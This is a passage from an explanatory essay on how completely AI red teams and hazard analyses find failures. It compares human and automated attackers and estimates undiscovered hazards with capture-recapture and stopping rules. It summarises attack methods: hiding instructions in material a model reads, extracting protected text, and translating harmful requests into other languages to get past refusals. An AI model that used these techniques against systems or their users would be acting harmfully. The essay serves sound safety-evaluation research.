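These were older models, such as GPT-4o. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases set aside from a collection of 3,000 from real car-safety projects. In every case, the car produced drive force that nobody had asked for. The models received details such as the road layout, weather and speeds. They had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger under the industry's standard.

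The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but no model scored above 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the chain of events fitted the particular scenario. They often left out the detail that made the situation dangerous. They were also poor at rating risk, and asking them to write out their reasoning made this worse. Among cases that needed special safety measures, the share that the models wrongly rated as needing none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

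*SAFARI* is a hard test of detail, but it doesn't test whether a model can imagine a malfunction, because every case came with the malfunction already named. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) comes a little closer to testing this. Five older models almost always noticed when one sensor passed its safety limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was still within its limit. Newer models may well do better. Human teams also have trouble with hazards that need two things to go wrong, so software with the same weakness would add little where help is most needed.

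How people and AI tools work together also matters. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT too unreliable to carry out STPA alone, but thought that with careful design it might outperform human experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini worked alone. These results fit Taylor's experience with much older software.

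### People against automated attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a public website of security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, people had to make a model reveal text it was supposed to protect. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

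The 69.5% includes people who used both approaches on the same puzzle, who made up more than half of the automated group. They succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for people who used automation alone. This sits awkwardly with Mulla and colleagues' recommendation to combine human creativity with automated execution. The most likely explanation is that people wrote a program after failing by hand, so they used both approaches on the puzzles they found hardest.

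People chose for themselves whether to attack manually or with automation, which makes the main comparison difficult to interpret. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. The researchers also had to infer from the logs who had used automation. They began by labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who typed three prompts and left without solving the puzzle counts as a failure of the manual approach.

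Persistence is an advantage of software, though. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. One automated session failed 613 times before a small variation worked, and few people would have kept going that long. Successful manual sessions were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people rarely automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

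All the researchers worked for Dreadnode, which runs the website and also offers an automated red-teaming agent. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* presents the agent as a way to probe for a wide range of risks. This is a reason to examine closely choices such as counting mixed approaches as automated, although separating them from fully automated ones makes automation look better.

A newer comparison shows a much larger gap. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name, which the company trained to attack other models by rewarding it whenever it made one fail. People and GPT‑Red each tried to hijack GPT‑5.1 by hiding instructions in material it would read. GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT‑Red's training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

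OpenAI was testing its own tool, and a share of scenarios doesn't show how many attempts each side made or how long they took. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives general reasons for caution about such comparisons. Entrants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average performance is a poor measure of what a good human attacker could do. An attempt by a person also takes far more time and effort than one by a program. Instructions can also affect the results, as Feffer and colleagues found with AI attackers.

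Even so, caveats like these can't fully explain a gap as large as 84% against 13%. When someone has already decided what counts as a failure, good automated attackers now probably find more failures than most human testers do.

That condition applied in both comparisons. Every puzzle on the Dreadnode website had a known secret, and every OpenAI scenario specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success. The same is true of newer methods. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, improved an automated attacker by having the target explain why each attack failed, and reached a success rate of 63.2%. They tested it in four business settings, and both the settings and the forms of attack were chosen beforehand. None of these contests gave either side credit for noticing a harm the organisers had left out.

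### What an optimiser cannot see

Gaikwad's paper, the source of the earlier comparison with cash machines and pulse oximeters, is partly a reply to people who think such results make human testers dispensable. Gaikwad begins by claiming that a test reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. That person chooses the harms, attacks and settings, which at present usually means English prompts, American or British law, and Western institutions. This is hard to dispute, but it is equally true of the instructions that human red teams receive.

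Gaikwad then argues that such a test rarely reveals harms its designers left out, citing an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in longer conversations in other languages than in single English prompts. Because this comparison changes both language and length, it can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner example is a set of questions written by 155 African specialists, which showed that English-centred tests overstated how safe models were in other languages.

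From this, Gaikwad concludes that automation within the test cannot close the gap. An automated attacker rewrites its prompts and keeps the ones that score well, but the score covers only the harms on the list. Suppose the shop rewards a program for extracting strangers' addresses. If the assistant tells one holder of a shared account where the other now lives, the program gets no reward, so it learns to try other attacks, and a faster program would learn this sooner.

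The history of cryptography supports the argument. Researchers found they could recover a secret key by timing a calculation, measuring the current a device drew, or provoking hardware errors. According to Gaikwad, these ideas came from people outside the original community, and decades of better automated code-breaking had produced none of them. In medicine, American regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Measuring the men in those trials more precisely would not have shown how the drugs affected women.

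Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language test set. Gaikwad machine-translated them into five languages and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A second model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics even when it did not refuse, leaving 50 plain requests and 25 with background text.

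| Language | Unsafe replies to 50 plain requests | Unsafe replies to 25 requests with background | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In all, 35 of the 375 requests in the other languages (9.3%) got unsafe replies, compared with none of the 75 in English. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times. This somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 375 requests are 75 requests each translated into five languages, and a few of those 75 could account for many of the failures.

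Translation and labelling are further weaknesses. Machine translation may have garbled some requests, but counting only those on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. The labels had no similar check, and no Yoruba speaker had read the six replies behind that language's 24% rate on requests with background. Gaikwad therefore calls the experiment an existence proof and asks readers not to rely on any single percentage.

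More importantly, the experiment doesn't test the claim about automation. Every request came from the English list, so the unsafe replies were known harms in another language rather than new kinds of harm. The idea of testing in Yoruba didn't come from the software either. The whole procedure was automatic and took about two hours on a laptop, which suggests that software can test in Yoruba with little time or computing power once somebody thinks of it.

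### Can an AI system propose the missing entry?

Gaikwad's conclusion is close to true by definition for a program that only optimizes a score. But a language model has been trained on text about domestic violence, joint accounts and Nigerian slang, and anyone can give it a list of harms and ask what is missing. So whether the conclusion holds for current AI systems depends on what people ask them to do.

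People mostly use automated tools to fill in details. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a goal in plain words, such as getting a model to write malicious software. One model writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a guide for scoring the replies. A smaller model then practises attacking. It improved even at goals it had not seen in training, so automated attackers are no longer limited to one fixed set of harms. But all of the goals, including those not used in training, came from an existing tool.

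OpenAI had earlier used a model to brainstorm attackers' goals. Given the category of illicit advice, the model came up with examples such as how to steal a car. Finding a blind spot instead requires identifying a category that is missing from the list. An early version of GPT-Red did discover a new class of attack, which worked over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. A human team might have missed this attack, but the failure it caused was one that OpenAI was already looking for.

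*Beyond Testers' Biases*, the study of the suggestion tool Weaver, provides better evidence that a model can propose subjects on its own. Before giving the tool to anyone, Yang and colleagues had a language model build a map of related subjects from a single phrase, such as "climate change". For four tasks, the maps contained an average of 91% of the subjects that people had identified independently.

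The model was old and had started from almost nothing, so this result counts against any strong claim that software can't think of what to test. But some of the subjects it missed were combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries, although it usually had both parts separately. The researchers also measured the maps against subjects that people had thought of, so a subject that neither the people nor the model considered could not lower the score.

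To test Gaikwad's conclusion fairly, researchers could take a good list of harms, remove several categories, and ask a model to name what was missing. People from the affected countries or professions would do the same without seeing the model's answers. Some of the missing categories should come from incidents that happened after the model's training, so that it could not rely only on remembering the original list. If the model found these as often as the people did, the result would seriously weaken the argument. The study would be fairly inexpensive and would test the conclusion more directly than another comparison of success rates.

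Gaikwad similarly recommends, on a larger scale, judging automated and human testers separately on how well they search a given list and how quickly they add new categories to it. Until someone does this, the most defensible reading is that AI systems can suggest missing harms, but most automated red teams don't ask them to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that software for running tests can't help users decide what kinds of test to run.

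### What suggestions do to human testers

A person who reads an AI system's suggestions and decides what to do with them might find things the AI misses, and vice versa. Testers found more subjects with Weaver's suggestions, and those subjects were also more varied, covering 47.7% more clusters of related subjects.

The suggestions also drew people away from some subjects. When testing opinions on feminism, testers who used Weaver examined violence much more often than the others did, but they rarely looked at women in science and engineering. Yang and colleagues suspect that the suggestions had anchored them. Each tester searched more widely, but the group may have come to miss the same subjects. Adding a seventh tester to the shop's six won't fix this if they all start from the same list of suggestions.

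Research on writing provides more direct evidence that AI suggestions make people's work alike. Gaikwad cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions pushed participants' writing towards Western styles and helped the Americans more. A red team that recruited people from several countries for their different experience would have reason to worry about a similar effect, although the evidence concerns writing style rather than the choice of what to test.

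How a tool produces its suggestions probably matters. AdaTest, an earlier tool, gives a language model the tests a person has already written and has it generate similar ones. This helps testers quickly explore near a known failure but does little to help them find different kinds. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) added a box where testers could request whatever they wanted, along with ready-made requests based on how six experts had worked. One requests a list of the different types of test that a subject might need.

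Six employees of a technology company then used the new version for half an hour each. Three looked for wrong answers from a chatbot, and three looked for bias in a program that rates text as positive or negative. The language model wrote 80% of the tests that exposed bias and 64% of those that exposed wrong answers. People still supplied many of the starting points. For example, one employee had a child's maths textbook nearby and began by asking the chatbot to do sums.

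The testers created 27 topics between them, and only two overlapped, so the AI's suggestions did not make everyone's ideas the same in this small group. However, the study had no comparison group working without the tool. The researchers also gave the testers looking for bias a list of 13 topics at the start. These testers went straight to the list and did no open exploration, so the list, rather than the AI, narrowed their search.

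Red teams can also ask a model for suggestions from a particular person's point of view. One expert whom Rastogi and colleagues watched asked for sentences on behalf of a new employee. The shop could ask what a recently separated customer might worry about, and the model might well suggest shared accounts. But somebody has to choose the persona, and a team that thinks only of thieves and pranksters will choose only those. A model's portrayal of a Yoruba-speaking customer may also be a stereotype. Personas seem to add variety with little effort, but asking real customers is probably much better.

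### Whether people should search first

The worry about anchoring suggests that testers should make their own list before they see the AI's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops this worry into a mathematical model of safety engineers working with AI. In the model, an AI draft harms the human search in four ways. The draft frames what counts as a hazard, engineers spend their time checking it instead of looking for what it lacks, they doubt any hazard the AI did not find, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

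Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. Siddique assumes that framing leaves the engineer with 80% of their ability to find what the AI missed, that checking leaves 30% of that, self-doubt 70%, and the shorter schedule 60%. Multiplying these gives about 10%, so the engineer finds only about 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68,

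or 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer searches first and then asks the AI for additions, the model gives 90%.

Siddique says the numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them. They also favour the second arrangement, because the calculation applies the 40% cut in time to the engineer who checks a draft but not to the one who searches first. Siddique's description of searching first does include the cut. With it, searching first yields about 67%, no better than checking a draft. If neither engineer loses any time, the figures are 90% and 70%.

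On this model, running the automated tool first helps only if the organisation still gives people time to search. That seems right, and more useful than the headline figures. An organisation that buys an automated red-teaming tool and then halves its testers' hours may find more failures but also have more blind spots.

A field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, provides better evidence that AI help can backfire. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did worse by 19 percentage points than those who didn't. The experiment didn't test whether it helps to work alone before using AI, but searching alone first is still a sensible precaution for red teamers, as it was with checklists.

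### Recording what the team has covered

Record-keeping is probably the easiest use of software to justify. The tool that Rastogi and colleagues built displays a tree of topics with the number of passed and failed tests beside each, so testers can see which topics lack tests. It also has a "not sure" button that sends replies they are unsure about to a separate folder. The shop's testers could have used such a button for an address that was correct but still felt wrong.

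Automated attackers can use such a record to guide their search. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that must cover several categories of threat and vary its attacks, whereas a simpler one would repeat whatever worked last. The system kept finding new vulnerabilities after other methods had levelled off. Requiring coverage and variety should correct the habit of returning to easy successes, which people also have. But the system can only balance its effort among categories that someone has given it.

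A complete record can also look more reassuring than it should. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies an AI version of STPA to the analysis tool itself. The tool identified 15 hazards and filled in all 156 places where a command might be unsafe. A full table was guaranteed, because the tool had created those places itself by combining each controller with each command and each way of going wrong. It also marked none of the 156 as inapplicable, which a human team would find odd. When the researchers used models from five vendors to analyse other systems, the most thorough model was more than three times as thorough as the least, so an AI analysis's coverage depends heavily on the model a team uses.

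Records are also of little use if nobody looks at them again. Pasman and Rogers complain that companies use HAZOP results only once and that plant operators often can't see them. They would like software to store the results so that operators can trace the cause of a fault and add scenarios from their own experience. A red team could use its test records the same way when customers complain. If someone reports that the assistant gave away their address, the shop could look up whether its testers had tried a shared account and accepted the answer, or had never tried one.

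## Estimating what remains unfound

Good records show what a red team has tried and found, but not how much it has missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals, because they never see them all. Their method, capture-recapture, estimates the total from the overlap between separate searches, and software engineers have borrowed it to estimate how many defects remain in a document. The method can't detect blind spots that all the searches share.

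### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose two teams search the same system independently. One finds *n₁* hazards, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* hazards are on both lists. The second team therefore found a share *m*/*n₁* of the first team's hazards. If those hazards are a fair sample of the unknown total *N*, the second team also found about that share of *N*. So *n₂* ≈ *N* × *m*/*n₁*, which gives

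*N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

In the two workshops at the London blood-thinner clinic, the SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72, but the number they shared is harder to determine. For example, Potts and colleagues called it a partial match when one group listed being unaware of a patient's transport needs and the other listed failing to identify special physical or mental requirements. Because one entry sometimes matched several on the other list, the table counts shared risks by their entries on the FMEA list.

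| Matches counted | Shared risks | Different risks found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and partial | 30 | 103 | 146 | 70% |
| Full, and partial as half | 23 | 110 | 191 | 58% |
| Full only | 16 | 117 | 275 | 43% |

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used a variant of the formula that corrects for small numbers, which gave an estimated total of 190 risks. The most generous matching still gives 146, which is 43 more than the groups found. The strictest matching nearly doubles that figure, so a total means little unless the researchers explain how they matched the lists. Entries that are not real hazards also inflate the estimate, because another team is unlikely to list them.

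### Hazards that neither team could find

If the clinic had 50 more hazards that neither group could have thought of, perhaps because the diagram they both used leaves them out, the true total would rise by 50 but the estimate would stay at 146. The SWIFT group would still list 61 risks and the FMEA group 72, and they would still share at most 30. The clinic did have hazards of this kind, such as the trouble with family doctors.

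Shared training can make a search seem more complete even though it finds fewer risks. Suppose both groups had studied the same examples, and their lists stayed the same length but had 45 risks in common instead of 30. They would have found only 88 different risks, but the estimated total would fall to 98, so the search would seem 90% complete instead of 70%. A company that gives two red teams the same sample attacks and then compares their findings could overestimate the search's completeness in this way.

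The formula can also fail when teams share no examples, if some hazards are much easier to find than others. A system might have 50 easy hazards, each with a 90% chance of being found by a given team, and 50 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would find about 50 hazards, about 41 of which the other team would also find. Together they would find about 59, and the formula would give an estimated total of about 61. The estimate would therefore leave only about 2 hazards to find, when about 41 actually remain.

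If a manager sends two teams to search different parts of a system, they will share few findings and the estimate of what remains unfound will be much too high. But red teamers often have similar backgrounds and work from the same guidance, so the estimate is more likely to be too low.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents and using incomplete logs to estimate the number of actions, which was already known. Two of the logs passed through relays that Theodoro shut down at the same moment, so they lost many of the same actions. With these two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates averaged 54 actions too low, against true totals of 316 to 353. The intervals were typically only about four actions wide, much too narrow to reflect the error.

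Adding a different kind of evidence, the state in which the agents had left the system, raised the 10 successes to 269. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. Counting them all as failures would make it 269 of 300.)

Two red teams that attended the same briefing may well miss the same failures. An appliance shop, for example, would probably learn more by comparing its testers' findings with customers' complaints than with the findings of six more engineers.

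The lists from the two London hospital teams that studied antibiotics allow a rough check of this sort. Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists, so the formula gives an estimated total of 147. The teams had found 83 of these, or 56%. The estimate from the hospitals' incident reports was 59%. The close agreement is probably luck, given how few reports there were.

### Experience in software inspection

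Software engineers have tested capture-recapture more thoroughly, because they can sometimes learn the true number of defects later. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) used experiments in which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected requirements documents for satellite ground software. Later stages of development revealed the defects in these documents. The researchers combined the inspectors into every possible group of two to six and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects.

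Even the best capture-recapture methods occasionally gave estimates that were far too high or too low. Briand and colleagues point out that this makes even a usually accurate method hard to trust, because a manager can't tell whether a particular estimate is one of the bad ones. They also tried plotting how many inspectors had found each defect and extending the curve to estimate how many defects nobody had found. This failed badly for one group that had found 13 of 15 defects, each of which at least two inspectors had found. A rule for choosing between the two methods avoided the extreme errors, at least on this data.

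The number of searchers also matters. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and estimates are substantially too low. By that standard, two groups at a clinic are too few. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that estimates were too low, which they attributed to assumptions that software work does not fully meet. They proposed using past experience to correct the estimates. That should help with defects that inspectors habitually miss, but only if somebody eventually discovers them.

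Few companies seem to have relied on these estimates. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the software research evaluated the models, and called for more experience in applying them.

Researchers have even less experience using the method with AI. Theodoro mentions a study that used it to estimate how complete language models' security audits were, treating each of several ways of auditing a web application as a separate search. Because AI did the searching, the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a human red team's findings.

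Capture-recapture could be especially misleading when it compares repeated searches by the same AI. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells security software, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed code for 17 classes of vulnerability. On average, it found everything in ten classes and nothing in four. The test was not neutral, because the company's own scanner had defined the vulnerabilities to be found. But if two runs find the same ten classes and miss the same four, their results will match almost perfectly, and the capture-recapture estimate of what remains unfound will be close to zero.

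### What a clean result shows

Red teams often look for one kind of failure and may not find it. Suppose a system fails this way once in every 1,000 tries on average. The chance that 520 independent tries all miss the failure is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. Kaur uses 520 tries because AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts.

A clean result is still some evidence of safety, and Kaur calculates how much. Let *p_u* be the failure rate of an unacceptably risky system and *p_s* the rate of an acceptable one. After *n* independent tries without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

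Λ₀ = [(1 − *p_u*) / (1 − *p_s*)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

| Tries | Risky rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 |

For a reader who started out thinking the two rates equally likely, the chance of the higher rate falls only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. The same 520 clean tries are much better evidence about common failures. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio would be about 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate would fall from 50% to about 7%.

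These calculations require independent tries, but testers often reuse templates. Kaur gives the example of groups of ten similar prompts, where results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. By the usual approximation, 520 such prompts provide only as much information as about 274 independent ones.

Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can provide much stronger evidence. For them, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the chances that a whole campaign would succeed against a risky system and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. But even a campaign of a hundred messages counts as one trial, because each message depends on the replies before it.

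The 90% and 10% are invented, and real figures would be hard to get. Kaur suggests measuring the first with a positive control, where testers try to break a model that the organisers already know has the fault. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them. The appliance shop could plant a leak in a copy of its assistant and see whether the testers notice. This would be a useful test of the team, but only for faults the shop has thought of.

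If nobody tries a class of failure, the chance of producing it is zero whether or not the system has the fault. The ratio is then

[(1 − 0) / (1 − 0)]ⁿ = 1,

however large *n* is. Clean results from accounts with one holder are therefore no evidence at all about accounts with two, unless there is some separate reason to think that the assistant treats both alike.

Researchers can estimate the rate of a failure from fewer outputs than direct counting needs, but they first have to decide which failure to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes making a rare failure more common, measuring the raised rate, and working back to the original rate. One such estimate took 4,096 outputs, and direct counting would have taken about 87 times as many.

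### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the shop's testers find nine new kinds of failure on Monday, five on Tuesday, two on Wednesday and none on Thursday. There may be few left to find, or the team may have run out of ideas or energy. In one of MacGregor's comparisons, a HAZOP team listed fewer causes in the later parts of a facility, where another review listed more.

Software can also stop finding failures while many remain. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that when older language models examined files with nine vulnerabilities, they typically found only three or four. Anyone who tracked only the number of new findings could have wrongly concluded that the search was nearly complete.

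The shop could check by changing how it searches. If two people from the phone line join on Friday and find six new kinds of failure, the earlier decline was mostly due to the team or its method. If they find none, that is a better reason to stop than another day of the original team finding nothing new, though the newcomers may share some of its blind spots.

Red teams can also use statistical rules to decide when to stop. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use for unseen species, is based on the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. If 40 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 4%. However, a developer who checks the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low may be stopping when it is low by chance.

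In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested the method on recordings of people using AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Using an automated judge for most sessions reduced the number that needed reliable labels to 896, but increased the total to 8,943.

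This guarantee requires a random sample of the use expected after launch, or a sample that differs from that use in a known way. A red team's attempts don't qualify, because testers choose them to cause failures. A trial with ordinary customers might qualify, and it would include couples with shared accounts about as often as they occur in real life. But reviewers would still have to recognise the leaked address as a failure.

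The guarantee also covers only how often new failures occur, not how much harm they do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely rare one could do unlimited damage. A 10% limit might be good enough for an agent that sometimes formats code badly, but not for one that can delete a company's records.

### Comparing success rates

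Attack success rates from different exercises often measure different things, so they may not show whether one system is safer than another or whether a system has improved since last year. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately.

One published comparison credited a new attack with an 89% success rate and an older one with 31%, but the new attack had 392 chances to get a harmful reply to each request and the older one had only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised requests 50 times each to an older model, with its replies set to vary a lot, and succeeded at least once for 83% of them. A high success rate may therefore depend more on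 the number of attempts than on the attack or the system.

Errors in judging replies can also make equally harmful systems appear different. Suppose two systems each produce harmful replies half the time, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge tends to raise false alarms about the first system and miss harmful replies from the second, it could report rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system.

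They don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. One harmful reply shows that a failure is possible, which is useful to know even without an estimate of how often it happens.

### What a report should state

To judge a red team's coverage, readers need to know how it searched as well as what it found. The shop's report could include something like this, with invented figures:

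| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Full text attached, with the three transcripts of the old assistant swearing |
| Participants | Six of the shop's own engineers, briefed together; nobody from the phone line |
| Time | Five days, 210 hours in total, with one hour for "other" |
| Access | Test accounts with one holder each; no access to the couriers' system |
| Classes tried | Insults: 900 attempts, 14 failures. Wrong prices: 400 attempts, 3 failures. Leaks to strangers: 520 attempts, none |
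| Classes not tried | Conversations of more than 20 messages; languages other than English |

The report should also define a failure and an attempt, and identify who judged the replies. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. If testers write down their findings separately before pooling them, the report can also include how much their lists overlapped, with a warning that all six testers had attended the same briefing.

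A team will probably think of some hazards outside its plan, as the FMEA group did when it set aside the question of whether patients understood their treatment. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record such issues and review them regularly in case the scope needs to change. The shop could list them under classes not tried, with the reason for leaving each one out.

Some details could help attackers, so a company may have good reason not to publish everything. It could give the full version to an outside reviewer and say publicly what kinds of detail it has removed.

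The last row of the table will always be incomplete, because the team can list only the classes it thought of. The other rows help readers find the classes it missed. For example, the shop's list of untried classes omits shared accounts, but someone who works at a refuge might notice that every test account had one holder and ask what happens when a couple separates.
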